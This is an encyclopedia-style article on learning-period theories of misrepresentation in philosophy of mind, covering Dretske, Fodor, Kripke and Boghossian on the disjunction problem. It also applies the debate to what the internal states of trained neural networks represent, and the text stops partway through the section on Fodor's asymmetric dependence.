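# Learning-period accounts of misrepresentation and the training distribution as what fixes meaning

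## Why causal theories of meaning struggle to allow for mistakes

In the philosophy of mind, a learning-period account of misrepresentation is a theory of how a state inside an animal or a machine can be wrong about the world. According to this kind of theory, what caused the state during learning determines what it stands for, so the state can be false when something of a different kind causes it later. The American philosopher Fred Dretske proposed the best-known version in 1981. Jerry Fodor rejected it three years later, and philosophers have been repairing or replacing it since. The dispute now also applies to artificial neural networks, because they too acquire their internal states by learning from examples, and philosophers haven't settled what those states stand for. Both discussions start from a difficulty with an older and simpler idea, that a state means whatever causes it.

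### A state that dogs and foxes both cause

A small group of brain cells might fire when a dog comes into view. If the firing stands for something and can be correct or incorrect, it is a representation. What it stands for is its content, which determines when the representation is correct. A state with the content "dog" is correct when a dog is there. Each occurrence of a type of state is a tokening, and a tokening that is false given its content is a misrepresentation. If the same cells fire when a fox crosses a field at dusk, most people would call this mistaking a fox for a dog, because the state means "dog" and is false on this occasion.

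That description assumes the content, which a causal theory has to explain using only facts about what causes what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the appeal of this approach to Dennis Stampe's work of 1977. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin Trudy, yet it is a photograph of Judy, apparently because Judy played the right causal part in producing it. Smoke means fire, and the rings in a stump mean the tree's age, even when nobody is around to interpret them. But natural signs like these are never false, because if the smoke really does mean fire, there is a fire. Thoughts are often false, so a causal theorist has to explain how this kind of meaning could give rise to a kind that allows for mistakes.

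The simplest version of the theory does not allow for mistakes. Fodor named it the crude causal theory, and Cummins, in the chapter *Covariance II*, restates it as the claim that a type of symbol expresses the property whose instances reliably cause its tokenings. Suppose that dogs have caused the cells to fire 95 times and foxes have caused them to fire 5 times. If the content is "dog", 95 tokenings are true and 5 are false. If the content is "dog or fox", all 100 are true. The theorist wants the first result, but the theory assigns content only on the basis of causes, and foxes are among the causes, so it gives the second. The five apparent mistakes are then correct reports that a dog or a fox is present. Explaining why such a state means "dog" and not "dog or fox" is known as the disjunction problem.

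A majority rule, on which a state means whatever causes most of its firings, gives the right answer when dogs cause 95 firings and foxes cause 5, but only by luck. A prey animal may do well with an alarm state that harmless rustlings in the grass set off nine times for each time a predator does, because a needless dash wastes little energy and a missed predator can be fatal. Under a majority rule, that state would mean "harmless rustling" and would be mistaken only when a predator set it off. Choosing the content that matches the most firings does not help either, because "dog or fox", like any disjunction, matches at least as many firings as either of its parts.

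A subtler reply is that "dog or fox" covers too many foxes. Suppose the animal has met 50 foxes, 45 of them in daylight, and the daylight foxes never made the cells fire. "Dog or fox" then covers every firing, but it also covers 45 foxes that caused none. The crude theorist can fix this by narrowing the content to "dog or fox at dusk", which still covers every firing and leaves out the daylight foxes. Cummins gives the example of a cat called Graycat that sets off someone's dog symbol. The route from Graycat to the symbol may look unreliable, but a sufficiently detailed description of the circumstances will make it reliable, since it worked in exactly those circumstances. The crude theorist can therefore treat any reason for calling the tokening a mistake as a better reason for revising the content.

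Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, drew a more general argument from the example. Suppose a state of affairs is a symbol's truth condition because it caused the symbol. Nothing merely possible causes anything, so the state of affairs must have obtained, which makes the symbol true. Causation can therefore give a symbol a truth condition only when that condition is satisfied. Fodor did not present this argument as decisive, and he still thought some causal theory was the best hope for a science of the mind, but he denied that anyone had yet found a way around the problem.

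A causal theory of meaning has to do more than explain why the cells don't stand for foxes. Foxes are the most natural unwanted cause, but LSD, a well-placed electrode, or someone asking what kind of animal is named Fido could also make the cells fire. Each dog also affects the cells through an image on the retina, so that image is another candidate for what they stand for.

### What people would say and what they should say

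The same difficulty also arose in the philosophy of language, from a different question. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke asked what fact about a speaker makes it true that she means addition by the plus sign. The book is best known for "quus", a rival function that agrees with addition on every sum she has worked out so far. But one of Kripke's objections doesn't depend on quus. It concerns the proposal that meaning is a matter of dispositions, so that to mean addition by "+" is to be disposed to give the sum when asked.

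People are also disposed to make mistakes, some of them systematic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the case of Smith, who reliably forgets to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If Smith's dispositions fix what he means, then he means a function like addition without carrying, rather than addition itself, and 28 is the right answer for that function. This is implausible, but the dispositional theorist cannot say that Smith means to add and gets the sum wrong. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains the objection, the theorist was supposed to work out the function from Smith's answers, and has no independent way to tell what he intends.

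Kripke saw this as a symptom of a deeper problem, which is that what a speaker means bears on what she should answer, whereas a disposition settles only what she would answer. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, a survey of the debate Kripke had started, was more cautious about whether this contrast defeats every dispositional theory, but he was blunt about the crude version. He argued that a causal theory is a kind of dispositional theory, since it identifies what a mental symbol means with the property its owner is disposed to apply it to. Someone who means horse by "horse" will also, on a dark enough night, apply it to a cow that looks like one. The theory therefore gets the extension wrong, by implying that "horse" means "horse or cow". Worse, it makes error impossible by definition, because whatever the person is disposed to call a horse counts as one.

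Appealing to the community's dispositions does not help much. If a disposition were correct when it agreed with the community's, Smith would count as mistaken, but mistakes that the whole community shares would still count as correct. A cow that fools one person on a dark night will fool others with similar eyesight, and Boghossian asks what would stop it from fooling 17,000 of them.

### Letting only some situations count

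The usual remedy is to let only some situations fix the content of a state. In other situations the state keeps that content and can therefore be false. If only daylight encounters at close range count, the content is "dog", because only dogs set off the cells in those encounters, and the fox at dusk causes a misrepresentation. To apply this remedy to the 100 firings, the theorist needs a reason to exclude the five caused by foxes before working out the content.

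Most of the competing theories differ over which situations fix a representation's meaning. Stampe appealed to normal conditions. Others appeal to the conditions in which natural selection shaped the mechanism, or to which causal laws depend on others. Dretske appealed to learning, and proposed that meaning is fixed in the situations in which the subject acquired the representation.

A causal theory that fixes meaning by what causes a state in privileged situations has to meet two demands, which Boghossian argued are hard to meet together. First, the subject must make no errors in those situations, or else the things they mistake for dogs will count as part of what "dog" means. Second, the theorist must specify the situations without using the notion of meaning, or any notion that presupposes it, such as belief or intention. Otherwise the theory assumes what it set out to explain. Either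 demand is easy to meet alone. "Situations in which the subject is not mistaking anything for a dog" rules out error, but nobody can apply it without already knowing that the state means "dog". "Good light, three metres, nothing in the way" doesn't rely on the notion of meaning, but the subject could still mistake a sufficiently doglike fox for a dog.

Kripke had found the same circularity in his opponents' position. To deal with sums too long for anyone to finish, they could say that the speaker would give the right answer if she had the means to carry out her intentions, but this assumes an answer to the question at issue, which is what function she intends. A later attempt by Jared Warren (2020), described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is more careful. It counts only the answers that a speaker stably gives in the great majority of normal situations, when she is sober, rested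 and clearheaded. This deals well with slips, but less well with Smith, who may be clearheaded every time he forgets to carry.

Boghossian then argued that the two demands can never be met together. What a person comes to believe on seeing something depends on what else she believes. Someone looking at a currawong, an Australian bird, may take it for a magpie because she thinks magpies look like that, because she thinks they are the only birds nearby, or because an authority she trusts has told her it is one. Endlessly many sets of background beliefs could lead someone who sees the wrong bird to think it is a magpie. Error-free conditions would have to exclude all of them, but excluding beliefs by their content already requires a theory of what gives beliefs their content.

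The argument is strong for creatures with many beliefs and many routes from a stimulus to a judgement. It is weaker for a simple detector, such as a cell that responds to a moving edge, because few or no beliefs come between the stimulus and the response. So the same verdict may not apply to human concepts and to every simpler kind of representation.

A theorist who meets both demands must still explain why a state that means "dog" in good light also means "dog" in bad light. One could equally hold that the content changes with the conditions, so that at dusk the state means "dog or fox" and is true of both. Fodor raised this objection to accounts based on normal conditions, but it applies to any account that privileges one set of situations, including the learning period. Any such account needs a reason why the content fixed in those situations stays the same in others.

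Some philosophers would drop the search for privileged situations. Jackman, in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, lets all of a speaker's dispositions contribute to meaning and counts a disposition as mistaken when it conflicts with more firmly entrenched ones. Calling a badly lit raccoon a cat is a mistake because the same speaker would call it a raccoon from closer up, and would deny that cats turn into raccoons when somebody approaches. This plausibly explains much ordinary error, but it requires a speaker with many related dispositions. It can't explain how a lone state could be wrong when there is nothing to contradict it.

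### Neural networks, and two senses of error

Learning looks like a promising candidate partly because it is a process in time that we can describe in physical terms. For artificial neural networks, that description can be very complete.

A neural network is a mathematical function built out of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the total. One common rule turns negative totals into zero. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1, the total is −2, so under this rule the unit outputs 0. The weights determine what the network does. They start out more or less random, and training adjusts them.

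In the simplest kind of training, each example pairs an input with a target output, such as a photograph with the label "dog". A formula turns the distance between the network's output and the target into a single number, the loss. One common formula takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right label. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph of a dog, the loss is about 0.11; if it gives 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The training program works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over many examples. Language models learn in much the same way at first, with a stretch of text as the input and the next piece of text as the target.

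The examples are a finite sample from a training distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible inputs and labels. Its support is the set of inputs it can produce. Distribution shift is a difference between training and later use. The inputs may change, as when engineers train a network on photographs from a city park and then run it on a farm camera at dusk. Or the correct answers may change while the inputs stay the same, as when an animal shelter stops filing dingoes under "dog".

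Suppose the park photographs showed dogs and cats but no foxes, and one internal unit learned to respond strongly to the dogs. A fox then walks past on the farm, the unit responds, the network outputs "dog", and the engineers mark the answer wrong. This is a scored error, meaning an output that a task's designers or users count as wrong, but it doesn't settle whether anything inside the network misrepresented the fox. If the unit's content is "dog", its tokening was false. If its content is "dog or fox", or "furry animal with a long muzzle", the tokening was true, and the network went wrong only in applying the label "dog". The disjunction problem therefore arises even in a system whose every weight can be inspected.

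A network can also give the right answer despite a misrepresentation inside it. The unit might mean "dog" and fire falsely at the fox, but be outweighed by another unit that is sensitive to bushy tails. Or an annotator may have mislabelled a husky "wolf", in which case the network's "dog" counts as an error though nothing in the network was false. The loss compares outputs with targets, so it bears on an internal unit only through that unit's effect on the output. The training program never compares the unit with the animal in front of the camera.

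Treating the unit as meaning "dog" because the engineers were training the network to detect dogs would break the second of Boghossian's demands. It would borrow the unit's meaning from the label, which gets its own meaning from the people who wrote it. We also cannot tell from 95 per cent accuracy alone whether the remaining 5 per cent are false representations or true representations of a category broader than the engineers wanted.

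## The view that causes during learning fix content

Dretske proposed that only the causes at work during learning settle what a state means. An accuracy figure, by contrast, describes how the state behaves now. He published the idea in a 1981 book, *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, then revised it in a 1986 paper, *Misrepresentation*, and again in a 1988 book, *Explaining Behavior*. All three versions start from a notion of information that rules out error, but they differ in how learning makes error possible.

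### Information that cannot be false

Engineers had already worked out a mathematical theory of communication, which measures how far a message narrows down the possibilities. A fair die can land in six equally likely ways, so one throw generates log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information. The number is the same whichever face comes up, so it can't tell anyone what the throw showed. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, wanted a theory of what a particular signal conveys, and not of how much signals convey on average. He kept the engineers' use of conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing given another, and built a definition on it. A signal r carries the information that s is F when:

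P(s is F, given r and k) = 1, and P(s is F, given k alone) is less than 1.

In a car, r might be the reading on the fuel gauge, s the tank, and F the property of having some petrol in it, while k is whatever the receiver already knows. The gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if the reading makes the probability of petrol 1. Under the second half of the definition, a signal does not carry information to people who already knew it.

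Background knowledge can also let a signal carry more information. Suppose a chess player hears that her opponent's knight did not move to a certain square. If she already knows that it moved to one of two squares, the message carries the information that it moved to the other. Since "knows" is a word about minds, including background knowledge, k, in the definition may seem to assume what the theory sets out to explain. Dretske replied that one can remove k step by step by applying the definition again to each piece of background knowledge.

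The probabilities have to reflect a lawful dependence. Two rooms may both be at 72°F, but a thermometer in one carries information only about that room, because it would have read differently if that room had been colder. Dretske later used the term "indication" for this kind of dependence, by which one state carries information about another.

Requiring a probability of 1 is strict, and it determines what a state can indicate while an animal is learning. Dretske had three reasons for the requirement. Suppose 0.9 were enough, and a signal gave a probability of 0.91 that an animal is brown and 0.91 that it is a dog. The probability that it is a brown dog could be as low as 0.82. The signal could then carry the information that the animal is brown and that it is a dog, but not that it is a brown dog, which seems absurd.

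A lower threshold would also break what he called the xerox principle. If C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C should carry the information that A, just as a good copy of a good copy preserves the original. With a probability of 0.91 at each step, and assuming that a failed step never gives the right result by luck, the probability is about 0.83 after two steps and 0.39 after ten. A chain could therefore fall below the threshold even though every step met it.

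The remaining reason is that no probability threshold below 1 fits the link between information and knowledge. Someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones without looking doesn't know that it is red. A higher probability doesn't help, since the holder of one ticket in a fair lottery of a million can't know before the draw that she will lose, although the probability of losing is 0.999999.

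The obvious worry is that no probability in the world ever reaches 1. The spring in a voltmeter might go soft, or a prankster might tamper with the wires. Dretske answered that we work out what information a signal carries against a background of stable conditions, such as the stiffness of the spring, and set the probability of their failing at zero. Similarly, we ignore the air molecules when we call a refrigerator empty. He admitted that the choice of which conditions to hold fixed is partly pragmatic. This matters for the later argument because a theorist who may set the probability of inconvenient possibilities at zero has some freedom over what a state indicates.

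Under this definition, information is never false, because if r occurs and makes the probability that s is F equal to 1, then s is F. He compares false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. Foxes caused 5 of the dog state's 100 firings, so a firing makes the probability of a dog only 0.95. By the definition alone, the state therefore carries only the information that a dog or a fox is there, as on the crude causal theory.

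### From information to belief

Beliefs differ from signals in a second way. A signal carries many pieces of information at once. If it carries the information that a figure is a square, it also carries the information that the figure is a rectangle and that it is not a circle. These further pieces are nested in the first, since anything square must be a rectangle and cannot be a circle. A belief that a figure is square has a much narrower content. Cummins summed up Dretske's 1981 answer as a rule that a state's content is the piece of its information that is nested in no other, which in this example is that the figure is square.

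Learning matters because it discards information. A two-year-old probably sees a daisy as well as an adult does, but the adult can see it as a daisy, while the child may see only a flower. Dretske compared seeing to a photograph. A photograph of an apple carries the information that it is an apple, along with its colour, its size and the orange next to it, while the statement "that is an apple" leaves out the rest. Acquiring a concept means developing an internal structure that works more like the statement, so that many different views of apples produce the same type of state. A system that passed on everything it received would not recognise anything, because it would not treat different inputs as the same.

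He explained how such a structure can be false by comparing it with a symbol on a map. Mapmakers use blue ink to carry the information that there is water at a certain place, and this gives that type of symbol its meaning. A particular patch of blue has the meaning because it belongs to the type, even if a careless mapmaker has put it in a desert. The map is wrong in that case because the patch fails to carry the information that blue ink is used to carry.

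Dretske held that learning gives structures in the brain their content, somewhat as a mapmaker gives map symbols theirs. When a child learns what a bird is, adults show her birds and other things and give her feedback on her answers. The birds vary in colour, shape, posture and activity. If the teaching works, a structure develops in her head that responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. Dretske cheerfully called this development a miracle, but his theory requires only that it happens. The structure now has the content "bird". Later she sees an airplane and says "bird". The airplane has produced another token of the same type of structure, which still has the content "bird", so she has misrepresented the airplane.

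So the same structure can carry information during the lessons and misrepresent afterwards. While the child was learning, the structure's tokenings correlated with birds. The airplane appears after the learning period, too late on Dretske's 1981 account to change what the structure means. If the dog state had developed in lessons with dogs and cats but no foxes, its content would likewise be "dog", and the 5 firings at foxes would be mistakes. This gives Dretske a reason to exclude the foxes that doesn't depend on first deciding what the state means. Fodor doubted that learning ends sharply enough for this, or that foxes become irrelevant just because the animal never met one while learning.

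The comparison with a map has a problem, however. Blue ink on a map has a function because people gave it one, whereas the child's structure only has a history. The airplane affected that structure as lawfully as any bird did. To call this effect a failure, Dretske needed to show that the structure had also acquired a function, and that the function did not come from anyone's intentions.

### What the magnetic bacteria lack

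*Misrepresentation*, Dretske's 1986 paper, looked for functions in biology. As Feser (2010) explains, it distinguishes natural meaning, such as that of smoke, which can't be false, from functional meaning. When a faulty doorbell rings by itself, the ring is not a natural sign that someone has pressed the button, but we still take it to mean that someone has, because the bell's function is to signal this. People give a doorbell its function, but Dretske suggested that an organism's needs could supply functions without people, and he tried the idea out on the example of a marine bacterium.

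Some bacteria contain chains of magnetic minerals that line them up with the earth's field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes down towards the north, so a bacterium that swims north along it also swims down. According to the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006), such bacteria typically respond to high oxygen levels by swimming north in the northern hemisphere and south in the southern, which in both cases takes them down to water with the oxygen level they prefer. (The same report describes a New England species that does the opposite.) Dretske's version of the example treats the oxygen near the surface as deadly. If someone reverses the field by holding a bar magnet near the water, the bacteria swim up and die. The sensor then seems to misrepresent where the safe water lies.

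Dretske thought this was too quick. If the sensor's function is to indicate the direction of water with little oxygen, the magnet makes it misrepresent. But if its function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, it works correctly even near the magnet, and the bacteria die only because the field no longer leads to safety. In the seas where the bacteria evolved, following the field kept them alive because it led to the right water, so both descriptions of the function fit the biology. An organism's needs therefore don't settle whether its sensor misrepresents.

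A natural next step is to give the organism more than one source of evidence. An animal might detect a predator by either its smell or its shape, with both leading to the same internal state. The state can't mean just the smell, since the state often occurs without the smell. But it might still mean "that smell or that shape", in which case the animal would not be misrepresenting anything when a stuffed predator with the right shape triggered the state.

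Dan Lloyd later tried to explain how content is fixed by appealing to several channels instead of learning. Aizawa (1994), in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, describes Lloyd's imaginary device Squint, which moves forward only when two light detectors with overlapping fields of view fire together. A single light in the overlap makes Squint move, but so do two lights that are each visible to only one detector. Lloyd had to rule out the pair of lights as the content by insisting that a representation stands for a single natural event. Using several channels narrowed the possible contents, but he still needed this separate principle to choose among those left.

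Dretske's extra principle came from associative learning, in which an animal comes to respond to a new cue because the cue has regularly accompanied something it already responds to. After a few encounters with predators, the sound of snapping twigs may also produce the animal's predator state. Later the animal may learn another cue and lose an old one, so the state doesn't indicate a fixed set of smells, shapes and sounds for as long as the animal has it. The state remains connected with predators, and the animal learns each new cue because of that connection. If the state has one function throughout, it is to indicate predators, and a stuffed predator that triggers it causes a misrepresentation. The bacterium can't learn new cues, so there is no such reason to say that its state has the function of indicating the water rather than the magnetic field.

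This is a good explanation of why a state might stand for something in the world rather than for that thing's effects on the senses. But it assumes that the state's function stays the same as the cues change. Someone could hold instead that the meaning expands as cues are added, so that yesterday the state meant "smell or shape" and today it means "smell, shape or snapping twigs". Each day's state would then be correct by that day's list of cues. Slater argued in *Naturalizing Semantics* that appealing to learning and to meanings that stay constant over time does not secure the possibility of misrepresentation. Dretske still lacked a fact about the learner that gives a state one function and keeps that function the same over time.

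### How a state is recruited

Dretske found a candidate for what fixes content by first asking a different question, about what beliefs explain. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the puzzle with someone who raises an arm to switch on a computer because they want to write a paper. If the nervous system can fully explain why the arm went up, it is unclear what is left for the wish to explain, and its meaning seems to play no part in causing the movement. Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, uses the example of an opera singer whose note breaks a glass. The meaning of the words she is singing need have nothing to do with why the glass breaks.

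The 1988 book distinguishes two things to explain about a piece of behaviour. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the difference with a garage door that opens whenever the day gets warm. The rising temperature bends a metal strip in a thermostat, the strip closes a circuit, and the current starts the motor. This is the triggering cause, and a complete account of it would still not explain why anybody wired a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps the owner wanted to cool the house or let the dog out. Whatever led to the wiring is the structuring cause, which explains why the strip's bending opens the door rather than lighting the furnace.

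In an animal, learning connects internal states to movements. Suppose a rat has an internal state, C, that indicates that a light is on. At first the rat presses a lever only by chance, and C has no influence on whether it does. But pressing brings food only when the light is on, so over many trials C comes to control the pressing movement, M. Dretske used the term "recruitment" for this process, in which learning gives a state control over behaviour because of what the state indicates. He held that C thereby acquires the function of indicating the light, and with it the content "the light is on". He counted such a state as a belief, or at least a primitive one.

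On the 1981 account, teaching fixed a state's content, and what that content did was a further question. On the 1988 account, a state gets its content and its job at the same time. The fact that C indicated the light helps explain why C now moves the rat's paw, although the triggering cause of today's movement is still a physical state of the brain.

Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, illustrates how this produces error with a case from Dretske. Monarch butterflies store a foul-tasting substance from the plants they feed on. Viceroys look like monarchs but, as Dretske tells it, are harmless. (Biologists have since found that viceroys can taste bad too, but the argument needs only some harmless mimic.) Suppose a young bird hatches where there are many monarchs and no viceroys. Seeing a monarch produces a state C in the bird, which eats the butterfly and finds it disgusting. After a few such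 meals, C makes the bird turn away. Learning has recruited C to control avoidance because C indicated monarchs, so C means "monarch".

The bird then flies to another valley and sees its first viceroy. C occurs, and the bird avoids the viceroy, although it is edible. The triggering explanation starts with light from the viceroy's wings and runs through C to the bird's muscles. The structuring explanation concerns the monarchs the bird ate earlier and involves no viceroys, so C is false this time. C would also be false the next fifty times the bird saw a viceroy, even if it never saw another monarch, because the number of viceroys it meets now doesn't change what made C a cause of avoidance.

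C has a different content if the bird also meets viceroys during learning. Suppose the bird meets 12 monarchs and 8 viceroys, can't tell them apart by sight, and goes into state C at all 20. The probability of a monarch given C is then only 0.6. Stich concludes that C can't indicate monarchs in an environment like this. It indicates "monarch or viceroy", so a bird that avoids a viceroy has represented it correctly. Two birds with the same brain state and behaviour could therefore differ in whether they are mistaken, purely because of where they grew up.

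That much is compatible with a historical theory, which makes content depend on history. But Stich also imagines a state where viceroys are common at one end and absent at the other, with their numbers falling gradually in between. Somewhere along the way, the meaning of C must change from "monarch or viceroy" to "monarch", and there seems to be no principled place for the change. The theory gives no clear answer for a bird in the middle that avoids a very rare viceroy.

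Rupert's description of recruitment would help. In his example, both cows and horses can produce a state, so it carries only the information "cow or horse". On his reading, the state's content depends on which animal was present when the behaviour succeeded and so strengthened the link. If only cows were present on those occasions, the state comes to mean "cow", even though horses still sometimes cause it. Applied to the bird, this reading gives C the content "monarch" in both environments. The bird learned to turn away because of the 12 monarchs, while the 8 viceroys were edible and gave it no reason to. Its responses to those 8 were therefore already mistakes during learning.

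This seems closer to the point of the 1988 theory, because the taste of monarchs led C to control avoidance. But C never strictly indicated monarchs in the mixed valley, so that can't be why learning recruited it. The theory has to rely on a weaker kind of correlation, and Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that this lets too many candidate contents back in.

The evidence that recruitment happens in real brains is best for the animals whose states we have least reason to call beliefs. In the neurobiology of their time, Lockery and Stich found states that vary with features of the environment, as Dretske's C does, and regions whose stimulation produces particular movements, which could serve as his M. Little was known about how rewards link the two, so they relied on classical conditioning, in which the reward follows a signal whatever the animal does. They judged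 that the account fitted the emerging findings well but was a poor model of human thought. Buckner adds that psychologists who compare species rarely describe simple conditioning in terms of representation, and keep that vocabulary for more flexible behaviour.

### Which part of the history counts

Several philosophers have kept the idea that a state's past causes settle its content, while changing which of those causes count.

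Jesse Prinz gives a special role to the first thing that causes a concept. *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content* (Artiga 2012) describes his view as saying that a concept stands for X if it meets two conditions. Xs must cause the concept in all the nearby possible worlds in which the person has it, and an X must have first given rise to it, as what Prinz calls its incipient cause. The first condition alone would let in lookalikes, such as mimic butterflies. The second, inspired by Dretske's learning period, is meant to exclude them. It also removes any need to say when learning ends, since a concept has its meaning from its first day. But it makes that meaning depend heavily on one encounter. Suppose that a caiman was the first animal to produce someone's crocodile concept, and that she has applied the concept to crocodiles ever since. On Prinz's view, she has been wrong every time. Prinz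 replied that the concept she uses now is different from the one the caiman produced. Artiga asks when the new one began. If it began with the first crocodile, then any misapplication could count as the start of a new and correct concept, and nobody would ever be mistaken. If it began later, then applying the concept to crocodiles went from wrong to right at one particular moment. It's more plausible that the meaning changed gradually, which a theory that relies on a single first cause can't allow.

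Robert Rupert, whose reading of recruitment helped with the mimics, has his own theory, the best test theory, which counts every encounter. It applies only to concepts of natural kinds, such as species and chemical substances. A concept stands for the kind whose members have produced it in the highest proportion of encounters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one kind produces a state in 4 of 6 encounters, another in 3 of 3, and another in 1 of 4. The state stands for the second kind, although the first has caused it more often. The theory can also explain the prey animal's false alarms. If the alarm went off at all 10 of the predators the animal met, and at 90 of 3,000 rustlings, the rates are 100 and 3 per cent, so the alarm stands for predators. Mimics are harder to explain, because if monarchs and viceroys always produce the bird's state, neither kind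 has the higher rate and the state stands for neither. The encyclopedia also describes a child who has heard "What animal goes oink, oink?" more often than she has met pigs. If the question causes pig thoughts more reliably than pigs do, the theory implies that her concept would stand for the question.

Dan Ryder's theory counts only the causes that helped a nerve cell to settle into a stable pattern. It is called SINBAD, short for "set of interacting backpropagating dendrites", where dendrites are the branches that receive a cell's inputs. Ryder supposes that the main branches of a cell in the cortex keep adjusting until their contributions match. Branches with different inputs can match reliably only if something in the world connects those inputs. If one branch receives signals about shape and another about sound, dogs can make the two match, because animals with that shape also bark.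 The cell then represents dogs, since dogs explain how its branches came to agree. A silent fox at dusk may excite the shape branch strongly enough to make the cell fire, but it makes the branches disagree, so it doesn't help explain their agreement. The firing is false even if the cell is still learning. Buckner counts Ryder as a forerunner of theories built around error correction, and this treatment of the fox suggests why. An advantage over the child's bird lessons is that the theory needs neither a teacher nor a run of examples free of foxes. But it rests on a specific hypothesis about how cortical cells learn, and if that hypothesis is wrong, the theory assigns no content.

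### The case for looking to learning

All these accounts try to pick out the situations that fix content without presupposing any content, which appeals to ideal conditions could not do. The bird's case does this well, because a biologist could record the type of butterfly, the brain state, the foul taste, and the strengthening connection without deciding what the state means. The lessons that gave the child her concept of a bird are more open to suspicion, because an adult who already knew what "bird" meant chose the examples, whereas nobody chose the monarchs for the bird.

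Evolution offers natural facts of a similar sort, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* identifies the appeal to functions as what unites a family of theories. For concepts, though, learning is a more plausible source of functions than evolution. Natural selection can shape a bacterium's sensor over many generations, but it is much less likely to have shaped the particular brain cells one person uses to think about skyscrapers or film stars, because these things are so recent and brains differ so much from one another. The person could have learned those concepts within a few years.

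On the learning view, the bird can also be wrong every time for the rest of its life. Under a simpler majority rule, it can be mistaken only while monarchs remain the usual cause of its state. The learning view matches how we ordinarily think of someone who moves abroad and goes on mistaking a local species for one she knew at home. We don't suppose, at least at first, that the meaning of her idea has changed.

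The strongest argument is one that Dretske added in 1988. Critics of causal theories, among them William Ramsey, Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, complain that the states in question merely pass causes along, so calling them representations explains nothing. Rupert replies with the example of a farmhand who has a state that both cows and horses can produce, and that sends him across the barn for a milking stool. The triggering cause can't explain why he fetches the stool rather than a saddle, because the same state could have been wired to either movement. He fetches the stool because doing so succeeded when there was a cow in the barn, and this is also what made the state mean "cow". If the reinforcement had come from horses instead, the state would have meant "horse", and he would have gone for the saddle. A theory that derives content from something unconnected with the farmhand's past successes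 would have to explain separately why a state with that content is so well suited to milking.

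## The view that present dependence or later correction fixes content

On Dretske's account, the bird that avoids a viceroy is mistaken because of the monarchs it ate earlier in its life. Fodor thought that content depends only on how a state is connected to the world now, not on its past. He set out this theory, known as asymmetric dependence, in 1987 and refined it in 1990. Brook and Stainton (1997) report in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* that by 1994 he was defending the view that mental content is nothing more than causal or lawful relations between the brain and the world. Buckner later proposed that content depends on the direction in which learning is changing a state. Fodor and Buckner both wanted the fox at dusk to count as a mistake, whatever the animal met while it was learning.

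### Why foxes depend on dogs

Fodor wanted to respect a feature of symbols he called robustness. Mariano's *Double Disjunctivitis* quotes him as saying that tokens of "cow" have many different causes, yet all of them mean cow. The crude causal theory can't allow this because it treats all causes equally, so Foder ranked them. Foxes make the dog cells fire because foxes look like dogs and dogs make the cells fire. If dogs stopped making the cells fire, foxes would stop too. But dogs would still make them fire if foxes stopped, perhaps because the animal had learned to notice bushy tails.

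The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the theory as three conditions. A state means "dog" if:

1. It is a law that dogs cause the state.
2. If anything other than a dog causes the state, its power to do so depends on the power of dogs to do so, and not the other way round.
3. This dependence holds at a given time, and is not merely a fact about how the connections arose.

A "law" here is the kind of generalisation geologists make about which rocks lie above which. It holds other things being equal, so it can still be true if a few dogs go unnoticed.

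If a state really means "dog or fox", neither connection depends on the other. The theory also handles a cause that was a problem for Rupert's best test theory. The question "What is a Sheltie?" can make someone think of dogs, but only because dogs can make her think of dogs. Fodor also doesn't have to meet the first of Boghossian's two demands, which was to find a situation in which nobody makes mistakes.

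The third condition rules out cases like Pavlov's bell. Food makes a dog salivate, and after enough pairings a bell does too. The bell has this effect only because food had it first. Without the third condition, salivation would seem to mean "food", and salivating at the bell would be a false report that food had arrived. But the bell's effect depends on food's effect only historically. If food lost its effect on the dog, the bell wouldn't immediately lose its own. With the fox, Fodor thought, the two effects would disappear together.

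In *Covariance II*, Cummins tests this condition on Broomhilda, a girl whose tribe needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that the children practise on shrews, and she has never seen a mouse. Cummins thinks that her state nevertheless means "mouse", so that shrews trigger it falsely. Yet nobody would have trained her on shrews if the tribe hadn't wanted mice, and she couldn't respond to mice if she hadn't practised on shrews. Each connection therefore depends on the other, which suggests that her state means "mouse or shrew". Fodor replied that only her present dispositions count, however she acquired them. Cummins found this ad hoc. The case is at least as awkward for Dretske's 1981 account, because shrews caused every tokening during her lessons.

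### Breaking the connections

The theory relies on claims about what would happen if dogs or foxes lost their effect on the cells, which could happen in more than one way. Adapting Cummins's argument to the dog cells, suppose that both animals act on the cells by looking doglike. If the cells stopped responding to doglike looks, neither animal would set them off. If foxes stopped looking doglike, only dogs would. If a disfiguring disease stopped dogs from looking doglike, only foxes would. Fodor needs the first case when he imagines dogs losing their effect, and the second when he imagines foxes losing theirs. In the third case, the foxes' effect doesn't depend on the dogs' at all. Cummins conceded that Fodor could stipulate which case to use for each animal, but doubted that this would explain why the state means "dog".

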